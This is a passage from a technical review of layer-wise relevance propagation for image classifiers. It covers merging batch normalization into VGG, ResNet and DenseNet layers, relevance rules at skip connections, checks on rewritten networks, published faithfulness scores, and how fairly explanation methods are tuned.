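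*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) applies the positive-only rule without a bias and passes relevance through normalization unchanged. Merging would alter its maps only through channels with a negative scale. With the plain gradient instead, every normalization layer multiplies each channel's relevance by $g$, so relevance is no longer conserved.

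### Normalization after a convolution

At test time, batch normalization computes the following for each channel:

$$\mathrm{BN}(y) = s\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\eta}} + t = g\,(y-\mu) + t, \qquad g = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v+\eta}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance stored during training, $s$ and $t$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

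In VGG with batch normalization and in ResNet, $y$ is the output of a convolution, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{BN}(y) = \sum_j (g\,w_j)\,x_j + \big[g\,(b-\mu) + t\big]$$

This is again a convolution, with weights $g\,w_j$ and the bracketed term as its bias. Each output channel has its own $g$, which multiplies every weight in that channel's filter.

To check the formula, take weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5 and inputs 3 and 1. The convolution gives $6 - 1 + 0.5 = 5.5$. With a mean of 1.5, a variance of 4, a scale of 3, a shift of −1 and a negligible $\eta$, normalization gives $3 \times (5.5 - 1.5)/2 - 1 = 5$. For the merged layer, $g = 3/2 = 1.5$, so the weights are 3 and −1.5 and the bias is $1.5 \times (0.5 - 1.5) - 1 = -2.5$. Its output is $9 - 1.5 - 2.5 = 5$, the same as before merging.

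Padding causes no problem in this order. Both versions add the zeros around the edge before the convolution, so the convolution receives the same input.

The practical risk is merging the wrong pair of layers. Zennit goes through a network's layers in the order the code registers them, looks for a normalization layer directly after a linear one, merges the two and turns the normalization into an identity. This fails if the registration order differs from the order of computation. It also fails if the code applies a ReLU as a function rather than a registered layer. In a network that applies convolution, ReLU and normalization in that order, Zennit would miss the ReLU, merge the convolution with the normalization and change what the network computes.

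A smaller error can arise when software resets the normalization layer by setting its mean and shift to 0 and its variance and scale to 1. The layer still divides by $\sqrt{1+\eta}$, so it is not quite an identity. With PyTorch's default $\eta$ of $10^{-5}$, each reset layer shrinks its output by about five parts in a million. *Densenet canonizations*, a proposed change to Zennit on GitHub, corrects this by setting $\eta$ to 0 during the rewrite.

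### Normalization before a convolution

Some networks normalize the inputs of a convolution instead of its output. Each input $x_j$ then has the constants of its own channel:

$$\sum_j w_j\big(g_j(x_j-\mu_j)+t_j\big) + b = \sum_j (w_j g_j)\,x_j + \Big[b + \sum_j w_j\,(t_j - g_j\mu_j)\Big]$$

The new weights are $w_j g_j$. A filter no longer changes by a single factor, because the channels it reads have different multipliers.

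The bracket is an ordinary bias for a fully connected layer or a convolution without padding. Guillemot and colleagues give this formula for convolutions in general, but it fails at the edges when the convolution pads its input with zeros. The original network adds the zeros after normalizing, so it doesn't shift them, but a merged bias adds the shift for every position under the filter, including the padding.

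Pahde and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a 3×3 input:

$$x = \begin{bmatrix} 1&2&3\\ 2&3&4\\ 3&4&5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Their normalization layer has mean 0, variance 1, scale 1 and shift 1, so it adds 1 to each entry. The network then surrounds the result with a border of zeros and applies a 2×2 filter of ones, which sums each 2×2 window. The result is a 4×4 map, and each of its values splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that comes from the shift:

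| Location in the map | Number of outputs | Part from the shift | Example (output = input part + shift part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 12 = 8 + 4 |
| Edge | 8 | 2 | 5 = 3 + 2 |
| Corner | 4 | 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 |

The shift's contribution to the output varies with position, so a constant bias can't replace it. In the middle, the filter covers four normalized values and includes the shift four times. At an edge it covers two, and in a corner one. A constant bias of 4 would change the top-left output from 2 to 5 and make 12 of the 16 outputs wrong.

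The error affects a larger share of the output in deep layers, where the feature maps are small. A 3×3 filter with one pixel of padding overlaps the padding at 220 of the 3,136 locations (7%) in a 56×56 map and at 24 of the 49 locations (49%) in a 7×7 map.

The remedy is to replace the bias with a complete feature map. The software fills a map with the constant $t_j - g_j\mu_j$ for each channel, runs it through the original padded convolution and adds the result to the merged layer's output. This bias map depends on the image's size but not its content, so a new input size requires a new map. Standard convolution layers have no place to store such a map, and the GitHub proposal for Zennit attaches it with extra code that runs after the convolution. A rule that counts the bias must then use the map's value at each location.

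### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

Neither merge works directly in DenseNet. A normalization can't be merged into the next convolution because there is a ReLU between them. The transitions between blocks also apply normalization, ReLU and convolution in that order, as the MMPretrain source code shows.

Merging it backwards fails because each convolution feeds several normalizations, and one set of merged weights cannot match them all. In the GitHub discussion *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*, a Zennit developer gives this reason and suggests using the epsilon rule on normalization layers as a stopgap that gives slightly better maps. In the earlier example, that rule gave −2 to the first input and nothing to the second, so it does not replace a merge.

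Pahde and colleagues instead swap the normalization and the ReLU. The swap needs a modified activation function $T$ such that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x)) = \mathrm{BN}(T(x))$$

To find $T$, let $z$ be the input at which normalization gives 0. Solving $g(z-\mu)+t = 0$ gives

$$z = \mu - \frac{t}{g}, \qquad \mathrm{BN}(x) = g\,(x-z)$$

Where $\mathrm{BN}(x)$ is positive, the ReLU lets it through, so $T$ should leave $x$ alone. Everywhere else the ReLU outputs 0, so $T$ should return $z$, which normalization then turns into 0. If $g$ is positive, $\mathrm{BN}(x)$ is positive when $x > z$. If $g$ is negative, it is positive when $x < z$. Therefore

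$$T(x) = \begin{cases} \max(x, z) & \text{if } g > 0\\ \min(x, z) & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $g$ is exactly 0, there is no threshold. The channel is then constant and belongs in the next layer's bias.

The formula published by Pahde and colleagues has a sign error, which also appears in their 2023 workshop version. For a negative scale, the condition for passing $x$ should be $x < z$, but they print $x < -z$. For example, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of −2 and a shift of 4, normalization computes $-2(x-1)+4 = 6-2x$, so $z = 3$. At $x = 2$ the original network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$. The correct condition, $2 < 3$, is true, so the activation passes on the 2 and normalization again gives 2. The printed condition, $2 < -3$, is false, so the activation returns 3 and normalization gives 0.

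With a negative threshold, the printed condition can fail in the other direction. If the shift in the example is −4, then $z = -1$. At $x = 0$, normalization gives −2, so the ReLU should output 0. But $0 < 1$ satisfies the printed condition, so the rewritten network passes on −2. Channels with a positive scale are unaffected, so a DenseNet with few negative scales could show only a small discrepancy. The GitHub proposal adds this activation to Zennit as ThreshReLU. Both one-channel examples are useful tests to run before using that code or a new implementation.

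After the swap, normalization stands directly before the convolution, and the formula from the previous subsection applies:

$$\sum_j w_j\, g_j\big(T_j(x_j) - z_j\big) + b = \sum_j (w_j g_j)\,T_j(x_j) + \Big[b - \sum_j w_j g_j z_j\Big]$$

The end of the network needs one more step, because average pooling separates the last ReLU from the classifier. Multiplying every value in a channel by $g$ and adding a constant gives the same result before averaging as after it, so normalization can move past the pooling layer and merge with the classifier. PyTorch's DenseNet applies this last ReLU and the pooling as function calls, so the software first has to turn them into registered layers.

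#### Two orders, two canonical networks

A complete DenseNet layer applies normalization, ReLU, a 1×1 convolution, a second normalization, ReLU and a 3×3 convolution, in that order. The 1×1 convolution feeds only the second normalization, so software can merge that normalization either backwards into the 1×1 convolution, in the ordinary way, or forwards through a thresholded ReLU into the 3×3 convolution. The two resulting networks compute the same function, but LRP can give them different maps.

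Merging backwards first is simpler because it leaves the thresholded ReLU only before 1×1 convolutions and the classifier. None of these use padding, so every bias remains a single number. Merging forwards puts each second normalization into a padded 3×3 convolution, which then needs a bias map. The GitHub proposal offers both orders, and its author found that merging backwards first seemed to score better.

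An automatic search for adjacent layers can wrongly pair a convolution with a normalization. In PyTorch's DenseNet, the 3×3 convolution that ends one layer comes just before the normalization that begins the next. But in the first block of DenseNet-121, the first layer's 3×3 convolution produces 32 channels, and the second layer's normalization takes 96. The proposed method compares these dimensions before merging and skips pairs that do not match.

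Pahde and colleagues present canonization as a way to overcome the lack of implementation invariance. It does so when the procedure rewrites two networks into the same form, such as a ResNet with and without separate normalization layers. It is more limited for DenseNet, where the procedure has two possible outcomes depending on the order of its steps. A study that reports LRP maps for a canonized DenseNet should therefore state that order.

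#### What inactive units now contribute

An ordinary ReLU outputs 0 when a unit is inactive, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance. An inactive unit with a thresholded ReLU instead outputs $z$, which is rarely 0. Even an active unit can output a negative number, because DenseNet's layers end in a convolution, whose outputs can have either sign. For example, if $z = -2$ and $x = -1$, the unit outputs $-1$.

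This matters because some rules are designed for non-negative inputs, and only rules that allow negative inputs suit a rewritten DenseNet. Otsuki and colleagues' version of the positive-only rule keeps positive weights and multiplies them by the input, so a negative input produces a negative share. The original gamma rule also assumes positive inputs. Zennit has versions of both rules that allow negative inputs, and its positive-only rule selects terms by the sign of weight times input. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* defines its alpha-beta rule the same way.

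Even these rules can give relevance to a unit that the ReLU had switched off. Suppose a convolution has two input channels, both with $g = 1$. The first has $x = 3$, $z = 0$ and weight 1. The second has $x = -4$, $z = -2$ and weight −1. In the original network the second channel is inactive, so the output is 3 and the first channel receives all the relevance.

In the rewritten network, the second channel outputs −2 and contributes $(-1) \times (-2) = 2$. The new bias is −2, so the total is still $3 + 2 - 2 = 3$. The positive-only rule ignores the negative bias and divides the 3 units in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 1.8 to the first channel and 1.2 to the second. If relevance then passes through the activation unchanged, as in Zennit's LRP recipes, 40% of it goes back to a channel that had no influence on the output. The epsilon rule has the same problem, because it gives 2 units to the second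 channel and −2 to the bias.

The DenseNet rewrite therefore preserves the function exactly but can introduce a distortion that the VGG and ResNet rewrites do not. Pahde and colleagues still measured clear gains in faithfulness for DenseNet, so the benefit of removing separate normalization layers seems to outweigh the distortion.

### Additions in ResNet and concatenations in DenseNet

After merging, a ResNet consists of layers that also occur in VGG, except for the additions where skip connections rejoin the main path. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which applies LRP to all the standard ResNets, identifies these additions as the new element. LRP must divide the relevance of each sum between the block's output $F$ and the skip path's output $x$, propagate each share back along its path, and add the results at the block's input.

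PyTorch's ResNet adds the skip connection to the block's output with a bare operation rather than a layer, so no rule can attach to it. Zennit replaces this operation with an explicit sum layer. Without that layer, the plain gradient of the sum copies the full relevance to both paths. If every other rule conserves relevance, the total doubles at each block.

The choice of rule matters most when the two paths disagree. Suppose that the block outputs −3 and the skip path 5, so the sum is 2, and that the sum has a relevance of 2:

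| Treatment of the addition | Block | Skip path |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to both (plain gradient) | 2 | 2 |
| Divide by signed value | −3 | 5 |
| Divide by absolute value | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Divide equally | 1 | 1 |
| Send everything through the block | 2 | 0 |

Zennit's LRP recipes split the relevance $R$ between the block's output $F$ and the skip path's value $x$ in proportion to their signed values, which is the epsilon rule without weights. The block receives $R\,F/(F+x)$ and the skip path $R\,x/(F+x)$, so a block that lowers a positive sum gets a share with the opposite sign to $R$. The shares become very large when the two values nearly cancel. If the block outputs −4.9 and the skip path 5, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 is split into −98 and 100.

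Otsuki and colleagues divide by absolute value:

$$R_F = R\,\frac{|F|}{|F|+|x|}, \qquad R_x = R\,\frac{|x|}{|F|+|x|}$$

The two shares always add up to $R$, and neither can exceed it in size. However, a block that lowered the sum still receives positive relevance. They also considered an equal split, which ignores how much each path supplied, and sending everything through the block when the skip connection is a plain copy. Based on preliminary experiments, they chose the absolute-value split for all skip connections. If the skip path contains a 1×1 convolution, its share continues through that layer by the usual convolution rule.

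*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead computes the contributions along both paths and normalizes them before adding them at the block's input. Without the normalization, a difference in magnitude between the paths produces visible artifacts in the map.

"LRP on ResNet" can therefore refer to different procedures. Otsuki and colleagues bypass normalization, split relevance by absolute value, and then round the map's values into eight bins to spread out relevance that had concentrated in irrelevant regions. Zennit merges normalization, splits relevance by signed value, and does not round the map. A comparison between architectures should use one procedure for every ResNet and name the splitting rule, because VGG and DenseNet have no equivalent choice.

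Concatenation in DenseNet needs no rule for splitting relevance, because it places feature maps side by side without mixing their values. Each map simply receives the relevance assigned to its part of the result. According to Zennit's documentation, the ordinary gradient already does this, as it does for constant padding. When several later layers use the same map, backpropagation adds up the relevance they pass back to it. In a block of six layers, for example, the first layer's output goes to five later layers and the transition layer, so its relevance is the sum of six amounts. No relevance is counted twice, because each amount comes from a different layer's relevance.

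The amount of rewriting differs greatly between networks. The counts below assume that DenseNet's second normalizations merge backwards:

| Network | Normalizations merged into the preceding convolution | Normalizations merged into the following layer | Additions that need a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 53 | 0 | 16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 59 | 62 | 0 |

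Zennit's documentation lists ready-made rewrites for PyTorch's VGG and ResNet but not for DenseNet, which is the hardest of the three to rewrite, so researchers have to add that one themselves.

### Testing the rewritten network

A rewritten network must give the same outputs as the original. Otherwise, the attribution map explains a different function, as Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* warns. The test is to run both networks on the same images and find the largest absolute difference in any class score before the softmax.

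Both networks must be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the constants in the merged weights no longer apply. VGG's head also switches off random units during training, so even two runs of the same network would give different outputs.

The comparison between the original and rewritten networks should cover every class score. The GitHub script *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py*, which builds a canonized ResNet, runs both models on the same image in evaluation mode but prints only the mean of each model's outputs. The means over 1,000 classes can match even when individual scores differ, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The test should also use more than one image, since a wrong threshold affects only inputs on one side of it. The images should be the size used in the study, because a bias map fits only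 one size.

The outputs will not match to the last digit, because the two versions round at different points. In single precision, with class scores around 10, differences of about $10^{-5}$ are normal. Repeating the test in double precision separates rounding from mistakes, because rounding errors should shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions while a real error stays about the same size. This test can detect a leftover $\eta$ in the normalization layers, whose effect of a few parts per million can look like rounding in single precision.

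If the rewritten network's outputs differ from the original's, comparing the two networks block by block shows where the first error occurs. The outputs of VGG's merged layers and ResNet's blocks should match those of the original. In DenseNet, the outputs of the thresholded ReLUs will differ by design, so the comparison should use the output of each layer's final 3×3 convolution.

Zennit changes the network temporarily, so the original network also needs a check. Saving the weights while a rewrite is active stores the modified values. If two rewrites change the same layer, the software must undo them in reverse order to restore the original weights. Rerunning the original network after the maps are finished and comparing its scores with the earlier ones catches both mistakes.

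A network can pass the output test even when the rules are attached incorrectly, as a ResNet-50 with no rule for its additions does. A second check is to leave biases out of the rules and sum the relevance over the input. The total should be close to the class score, but in that ResNet-50 it would be about 65,536 times too large, because relevance doubles at each of the 16 additions.

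## What rewriting and tuning do to the scores

Canonization leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so any change it makes to an explanation score comes from how the attribution method handles the layers. Pahde and colleagues measured these changes on ImageNet for VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network whose blocks also rescale their channels with learned gates. They used up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes.

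### Scores before and after canonization

The study covers three rule-based methods. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to using LRP's positive-only rule in every layer. LRP-ε+ applies that rule to convolutional layers and the epsilon rule to fully connected layers. LRP-α2β1 differs from LRP-ε+ only in the convolutional layers, where it weights positive contributions by 2 and subtracts negative ones with a weight of 1.

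Faithfulness in this study is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The software blurs regions of the image in the order the map ranks them and averages the drop in the class's output over all steps. Sparseness is higher when a map concentrates on few pixels. Rank accuracy is the share of top-scoring pixels that lie inside the annotated box around the object, counting only as many pixels as the box contains. Mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that lies inside the box. Sensitivity is the average change in the map when the image changes slightly. Class similarity compares the map for the true class with the map for a random other class.

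Each cell gives the score before and after canonization. Higher is better in the first four columns, and lower in the last two.

| Network and method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Sensitivity | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Excitation Backprop | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| VGG-16, LRP-α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
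| VGG-16, LRP-ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, Excitation Backprop | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, LRP-α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, LRP-ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
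| EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP-α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP-ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
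| DenseNet-121, LRP-α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121, LRP-ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

DenseNet-121's scores change most. With Excitation Backprop, faithfulness rises from 0.15 to 0.31 and sensitivity falls from 0.57 to 0.17. Sparseness gets slightly worse, but Pahde and colleagues attribute the better earlier scores to maps that focused on small groups of pixels and did not represent the network's behaviour. They also advise caution with class similarity, which rises for DenseNet. A rise counts as worse, but maps that concentrate on the object will look alike whichever class they explain.

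Canonization leaves ResNet-18's faithfulness unchanged to two decimals for all three methods, but ResNet-18 is a poor guide to other ResNets. On ResNet-50, Excitation Backprop rises from 0.24 to 0.36, while both LRP recipes stay at 0.37. Without canonization, LRP would appear to lead by 0.13 on ResNet-50, almost entirely as a side effect of the normalization layers.

The VGG-16 scores must belong to the version with batch normalization, because canonization would not have changed those of the plain network.

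Canonization lowers the faithfulness of LRP-α2β1 on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this recipe suits EfficientNet badly, but that explanation is incomplete, because the recipe had the highest faithfulness of the three recipes on that network before canonization. Faithfulness also falls on Pascal VOC, where objects are less centred, from 0.18 to 0.11 for the fine-tuned network. Canonization therefore does not always improve scores, and a study should also report scores without it.

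### How much of the variation belongs to the network

The faithfulness column is a crossed design with four networks and three methods, so it can be split into method effects, model effects and interactions. Pahde and colleagues do not report such a split. The figures below are a new calculation from their published scores. Each share is a sum of squares divided by the total:

$$\sum_{m,n}(S_{mn}-\mu)^2 = 4\sum_m M_m^2 + 3\sum_n N_n^2 + \sum_{m,n} I_{mn}^2$$

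After canonization, the total falls from 0.0423 to 0.0301. The contribution of the method effects falls from 0.0062 to 0.0012 and that of the model effects from 0.0326 to 0.0235, while that of the interactions rises from 0.0035 to 0.0054.

| Networks in the calculation | Canonized | Model effect | Method effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| All four | Yes | 78% | 4% | 18% |
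| VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | No | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | Yes | 88% | 11% | 2% |

The method effect shrinks in the full set because Excitation Backprop's average over the four networks rises from 0.26 to 0.31, while LRP-α2β1 stays at 0.31 and LRP-ε+ rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The leading method also changes from LRP-α2β1 to LRP-ε+.

EfficientNet accounts for nearly three quarters of the larger interaction after canonization. Without EfficientNet, canonization reduces the interaction from 9% to 2%, which is no larger than the rounding in the published scores. For VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, much of what looked like a method suiting one network better than another therefore came from unmerged normalization layers.

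The model effect needs more caution because these are raw deletion scores, and networks differ in how sharply they react to blurring, whatever the map. A large model effect does not show that some networks are easier to explain. Comparing a network with its own canonized version avoids this problem, since the two give identical outputs for every blurred image. The rise in DenseNet's average from 0.22 to 0.32 is therefore a real gain. It also moves DenseNet from last to second of the four networks without changing its trained function, so part of any model effect can come from how the researcher prepared the network.

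The 4% method effect is weak evidence about attribution methods in general, because all three methods here are forms of LRP and two of them use the same rule for convolutions. The effect could be quite different if the comparison included Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

### Two neurons that redirect the relevance

A change of layout can also make LRP maps plainly wrong. Rao and colleagues show this with a grid of four images. Each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot influence that head's score. On the ordinary network, LRP assigns nearly all relevance to the correct image.

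They then insert a linear layer between the final feature maps and the classifier. Most of its neurons pass on the information the classifier needs. Two extra neurons sum the activations from the disconnected images, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The next layer adds the two together, so they cancel and the network's output for each input is unchanged.

Suppose the connected image contributes 4 to the output and the disconnected activations add up to 96. The output is $4 + 96 - 96 = 4$. The positive-only rule ignores the −96 and divides the relevance in the ratio 4 to 96, so 96% goes to images that cannot affect the output. In VGG19, Rao and colleagues found that this change shifted almost all the relevance to the disconnected images. The epsilon rule would avoid the error because it sends 96 units of relevance to one neuron and −96 to the other, and these cancel at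 the shared activations.

In this example, both networks compute the same trained function, so that function cannot be used to decide which layout gives the right map.

The best defence of canonization is that merging the steps of a linear calculation gives a layer with the same weights and bias, however a designer divided it. Rao and colleagues' extra layer is linear and feeds another linear layer, so merging the two would give every disconnected activation a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$ and remove the false relevance. Merging is a principled choice for this kind of difference, because the division into steps has no effect on the function.

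That defence fails when a ReLU separates the linear layers. Suppose both extra neurons compute the positive sum and pass it through a ReLU, which leaves 96 unchanged, and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. The function is again the same, but the ReLU prevents the layers from being merged, so the positive-only rule still assigns 96% of the relevance to the wrong images. Canonization therefore makes layouts more comparable but doesn't make any of them the true one. A comparison should treat it as part of the method.

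Two such neurons are unlikely to occur in a normally trained network. But large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel are a milder case of the same problem, and how LRP treats them depends on its settings.

### What the settings change

The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) derives its stabilizing effect. For a neuron whose negative contributions are $c$ times as large as its positive ones, with $c$ below 1, the positive and negative relevance it passes back has a combined size of

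$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

for each unit it receives. If $c = 0.9$, this is 19 at $\gamma = 0$, about 6.1 at $\gamma = 0.25$ and about 1.2 at $\gamma = 10$. If $c = 0.1$, it is only 1.22 even at $\gamma = 0$, so raising $\gamma$ changes little. The best value can therefore differ between networks, since a network with more cancellation has more to gain from a high $\gamma$.

The stability has a price. In the version of the two-neuron example with a ReLU, the disconnected images receive a share of $96\gamma/(4+100\gamma)$:

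| $\gamma$ | Relevance sent to images that cannot affect the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 83% |
| No limit (positive-only rule) | 96% |

Rao and colleagues tested $\gamma$ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and the positive-only limit on VGG19 and ResNet152. In their grid test, values up to 0.01 localized poorly, especially at the input, while higher values did well. They attribute this to ignoring negative contributions, which preserves the signs assigned at the last layers, where localization is already good. The resulting map depends largely on those layers and leaves out some of what the network computed, so tuning $\gamma$ for localization alone may select for that omission.

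Pahde and colleagues ran a larger search on a VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the layers into four groups (early, middle and late convolutions, and the classifier) and tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each. Testing every combination with and without canonization gave $2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$ configurations. Sensitivity depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the early convolutions, and class similarity mostly on $\gamma$ in the classifier. High values in the early layers improved the scores on all the measures, but the best overall combination was different for each measure.

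Canonization also changed which early-layer $\gamma$ was best for faithfulness. Settings chosen on the original network may not suit the rewritten one, so rewriting has to come before tuning. The published curves average over the settings of the other layer groups, so they show general tendencies, not the best combination for a new network.

Methods without propagation rules also have settings. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested several on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in a normal and an adversarially trained version, using 1,735 images that all four networks classify correctly. With occlusion, patches of up to 29×29 pixels produced a blank map for a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, because no single patch hid enough of the ball to change the score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

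Changing a setting in the same way can have opposite effects on two networks, even if they share an architecture. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area of the image that can be blurred to remove the evidence for a class. Increasing the blur radius made its maps noisier on the normal ResNet-50 but smoother on the adversarially trained one. A setting chosen for one ResNet-50 may therefore not suit another with different weights.

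Bansal and colleagues also found that averaging over a dataset hides much of this variation. Changing the occlusion patch by one pixel barely altered the maps, yet the localization error for an individual image varied by about 10% of its mean on the normal networks. For LIME, changing the number of image segments caused 130 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing the random seed. This score measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-ranked pixels are restored. A comparison should therefore fix and report the number of segments first.

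### The same settings or the same tuning budget

Using the same settings on every network takes little work, is easy to reproduce, and prevents researchers from favouring one network during tuning. It also shows how well the method works for someone who runs it with the defaults.

The same parameter value can affect two networks differently. The constant $\varepsilon$ in the epsilon rule is an absolute amount, so its effect depends on the size of a network's activations. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a neuron whose total input is 5 passes on 95% of its relevance, while one whose total is 0.5 passes on 67%. Default values may also suit the network on which researchers developed them better than others.

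*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides evidence of such a mismatch. The study chose settings separately for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 using 50 validation images, then scored them on 565 others. For LRP with the gamma rule, the best setting for localization was $\gamma = 0.25$ on VGG-16 and $\gamma = 2$ on ResNet-50. For faithfulness, it was 0.1 on VGG-16 and 0.5 on ResNet-50. Rao and colleagues describe 0.25 as the commonly used value. A comparison of localization that used it for both networks would have given VGG-16 its best setting and ResNet-50 one-eighth of its best setting. The gap could be larger, because 2 was the highest value in the search.

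Tuning each network separately avoids that bias, but every explanation method then needs the same amount of tuning. *EVO-LRP* used an evolutionary search to tune LRP's parameters layer by layer on 64 images for VGG16, guided by the same kinds of measures it later used to evaluate the result. It reports no tuning for the methods it compared with LRP, which include Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The tuned α-β rule reached a sensitivity of 0.27, against 0.42 for Grad-CAM and 1.16 for the simplest form of LRP. This shows that a search can improve LRP, but not that tuned LRP would beat an equally tuned alternative. The faithfulness scores are harder to use because *EVO-LRP* defines them as absolute correlations, which cannot exceed 1, yet reports values of 1.46 and 2.24.

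*Playing the Network Backward* also tuned its methods unevenly. On the two convolutional networks, it tried 544 settings for one of its own new methods, 30 for LRP with the gamma rule, three for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and one for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the new method scored 0.719 in localization and LRP scored 0.711, a difference small enough that the wider search could explain it. On VGG-16, the scores were 0.685 and 0.613, so a real advantage is more plausible there.

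Trying many settings also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose all settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of three settings will appear about 0.02 better than it really is, the best of 30 about 0.04 and the best of 544 about 0.06. Scoring the chosen setting on new images removes this bias but not the real advantage of having tried more settings, so a fair comparison needs separate test images and equal search budgets.

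Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, tune on 1,000 images and test on a separate 1,000. Their networks are two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier that scans its feature maps in four directions. They chose the settings on the smaller network and used them unchanged on the larger one, where their method's lead over its main competitor was smaller. The method may have less of an advantage on the larger network even with well-chosen settings, or these settings may not have suited that network. Tuning on both networks would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

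*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) argues that explanations cannot be tuned automatically because no single measure captures their overall quality. The search on VGG-13 supports that premise, since different measures gave different best settings. Researchers can still tune for one stated purpose, for example by choosing settings by faithfulness, naming that measure and reporting what happened to the others. A raw deletion score is usable for choosing settings because the search compares them on one network at a time.

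For VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, the better main comparison allows every pair of method and network the same number of tuning trials, and uses the same tuning images and the same measure to maximize. Methods with few settings, such as Grad-CAM, will not use all their trials, so the study should report how many settings it tried for each method. Running the published defaults as well takes little extra computation, and shows whether the ranking of methods on each network changes between tuned and default settings. If it does, the study should not describe that change as a difference between architectures.

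## Conversions that edit modules, replace the head or retrain

Canonization changes how a network divides its computation into layers. Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT often need only a smaller edit to the code that applies the ReLU. Class activation mapping (CAM) and the built-in explanations of some newer networks require training a model with a different head or different neurons.

### ReLUs that the software misses

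In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a module, which is an object that belongs to the network, or a plain function call. Attribution libraries change what a module does by attaching a hook, which is code that runs whenever activations or gradients pass through the module. They can't attach a hook to a function call.

Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, attaches its hooks for this method only to ReLU modules. According to Captum's source code, a ReLU called as a function keeps its ordinary gradient, and Captum raises no error.

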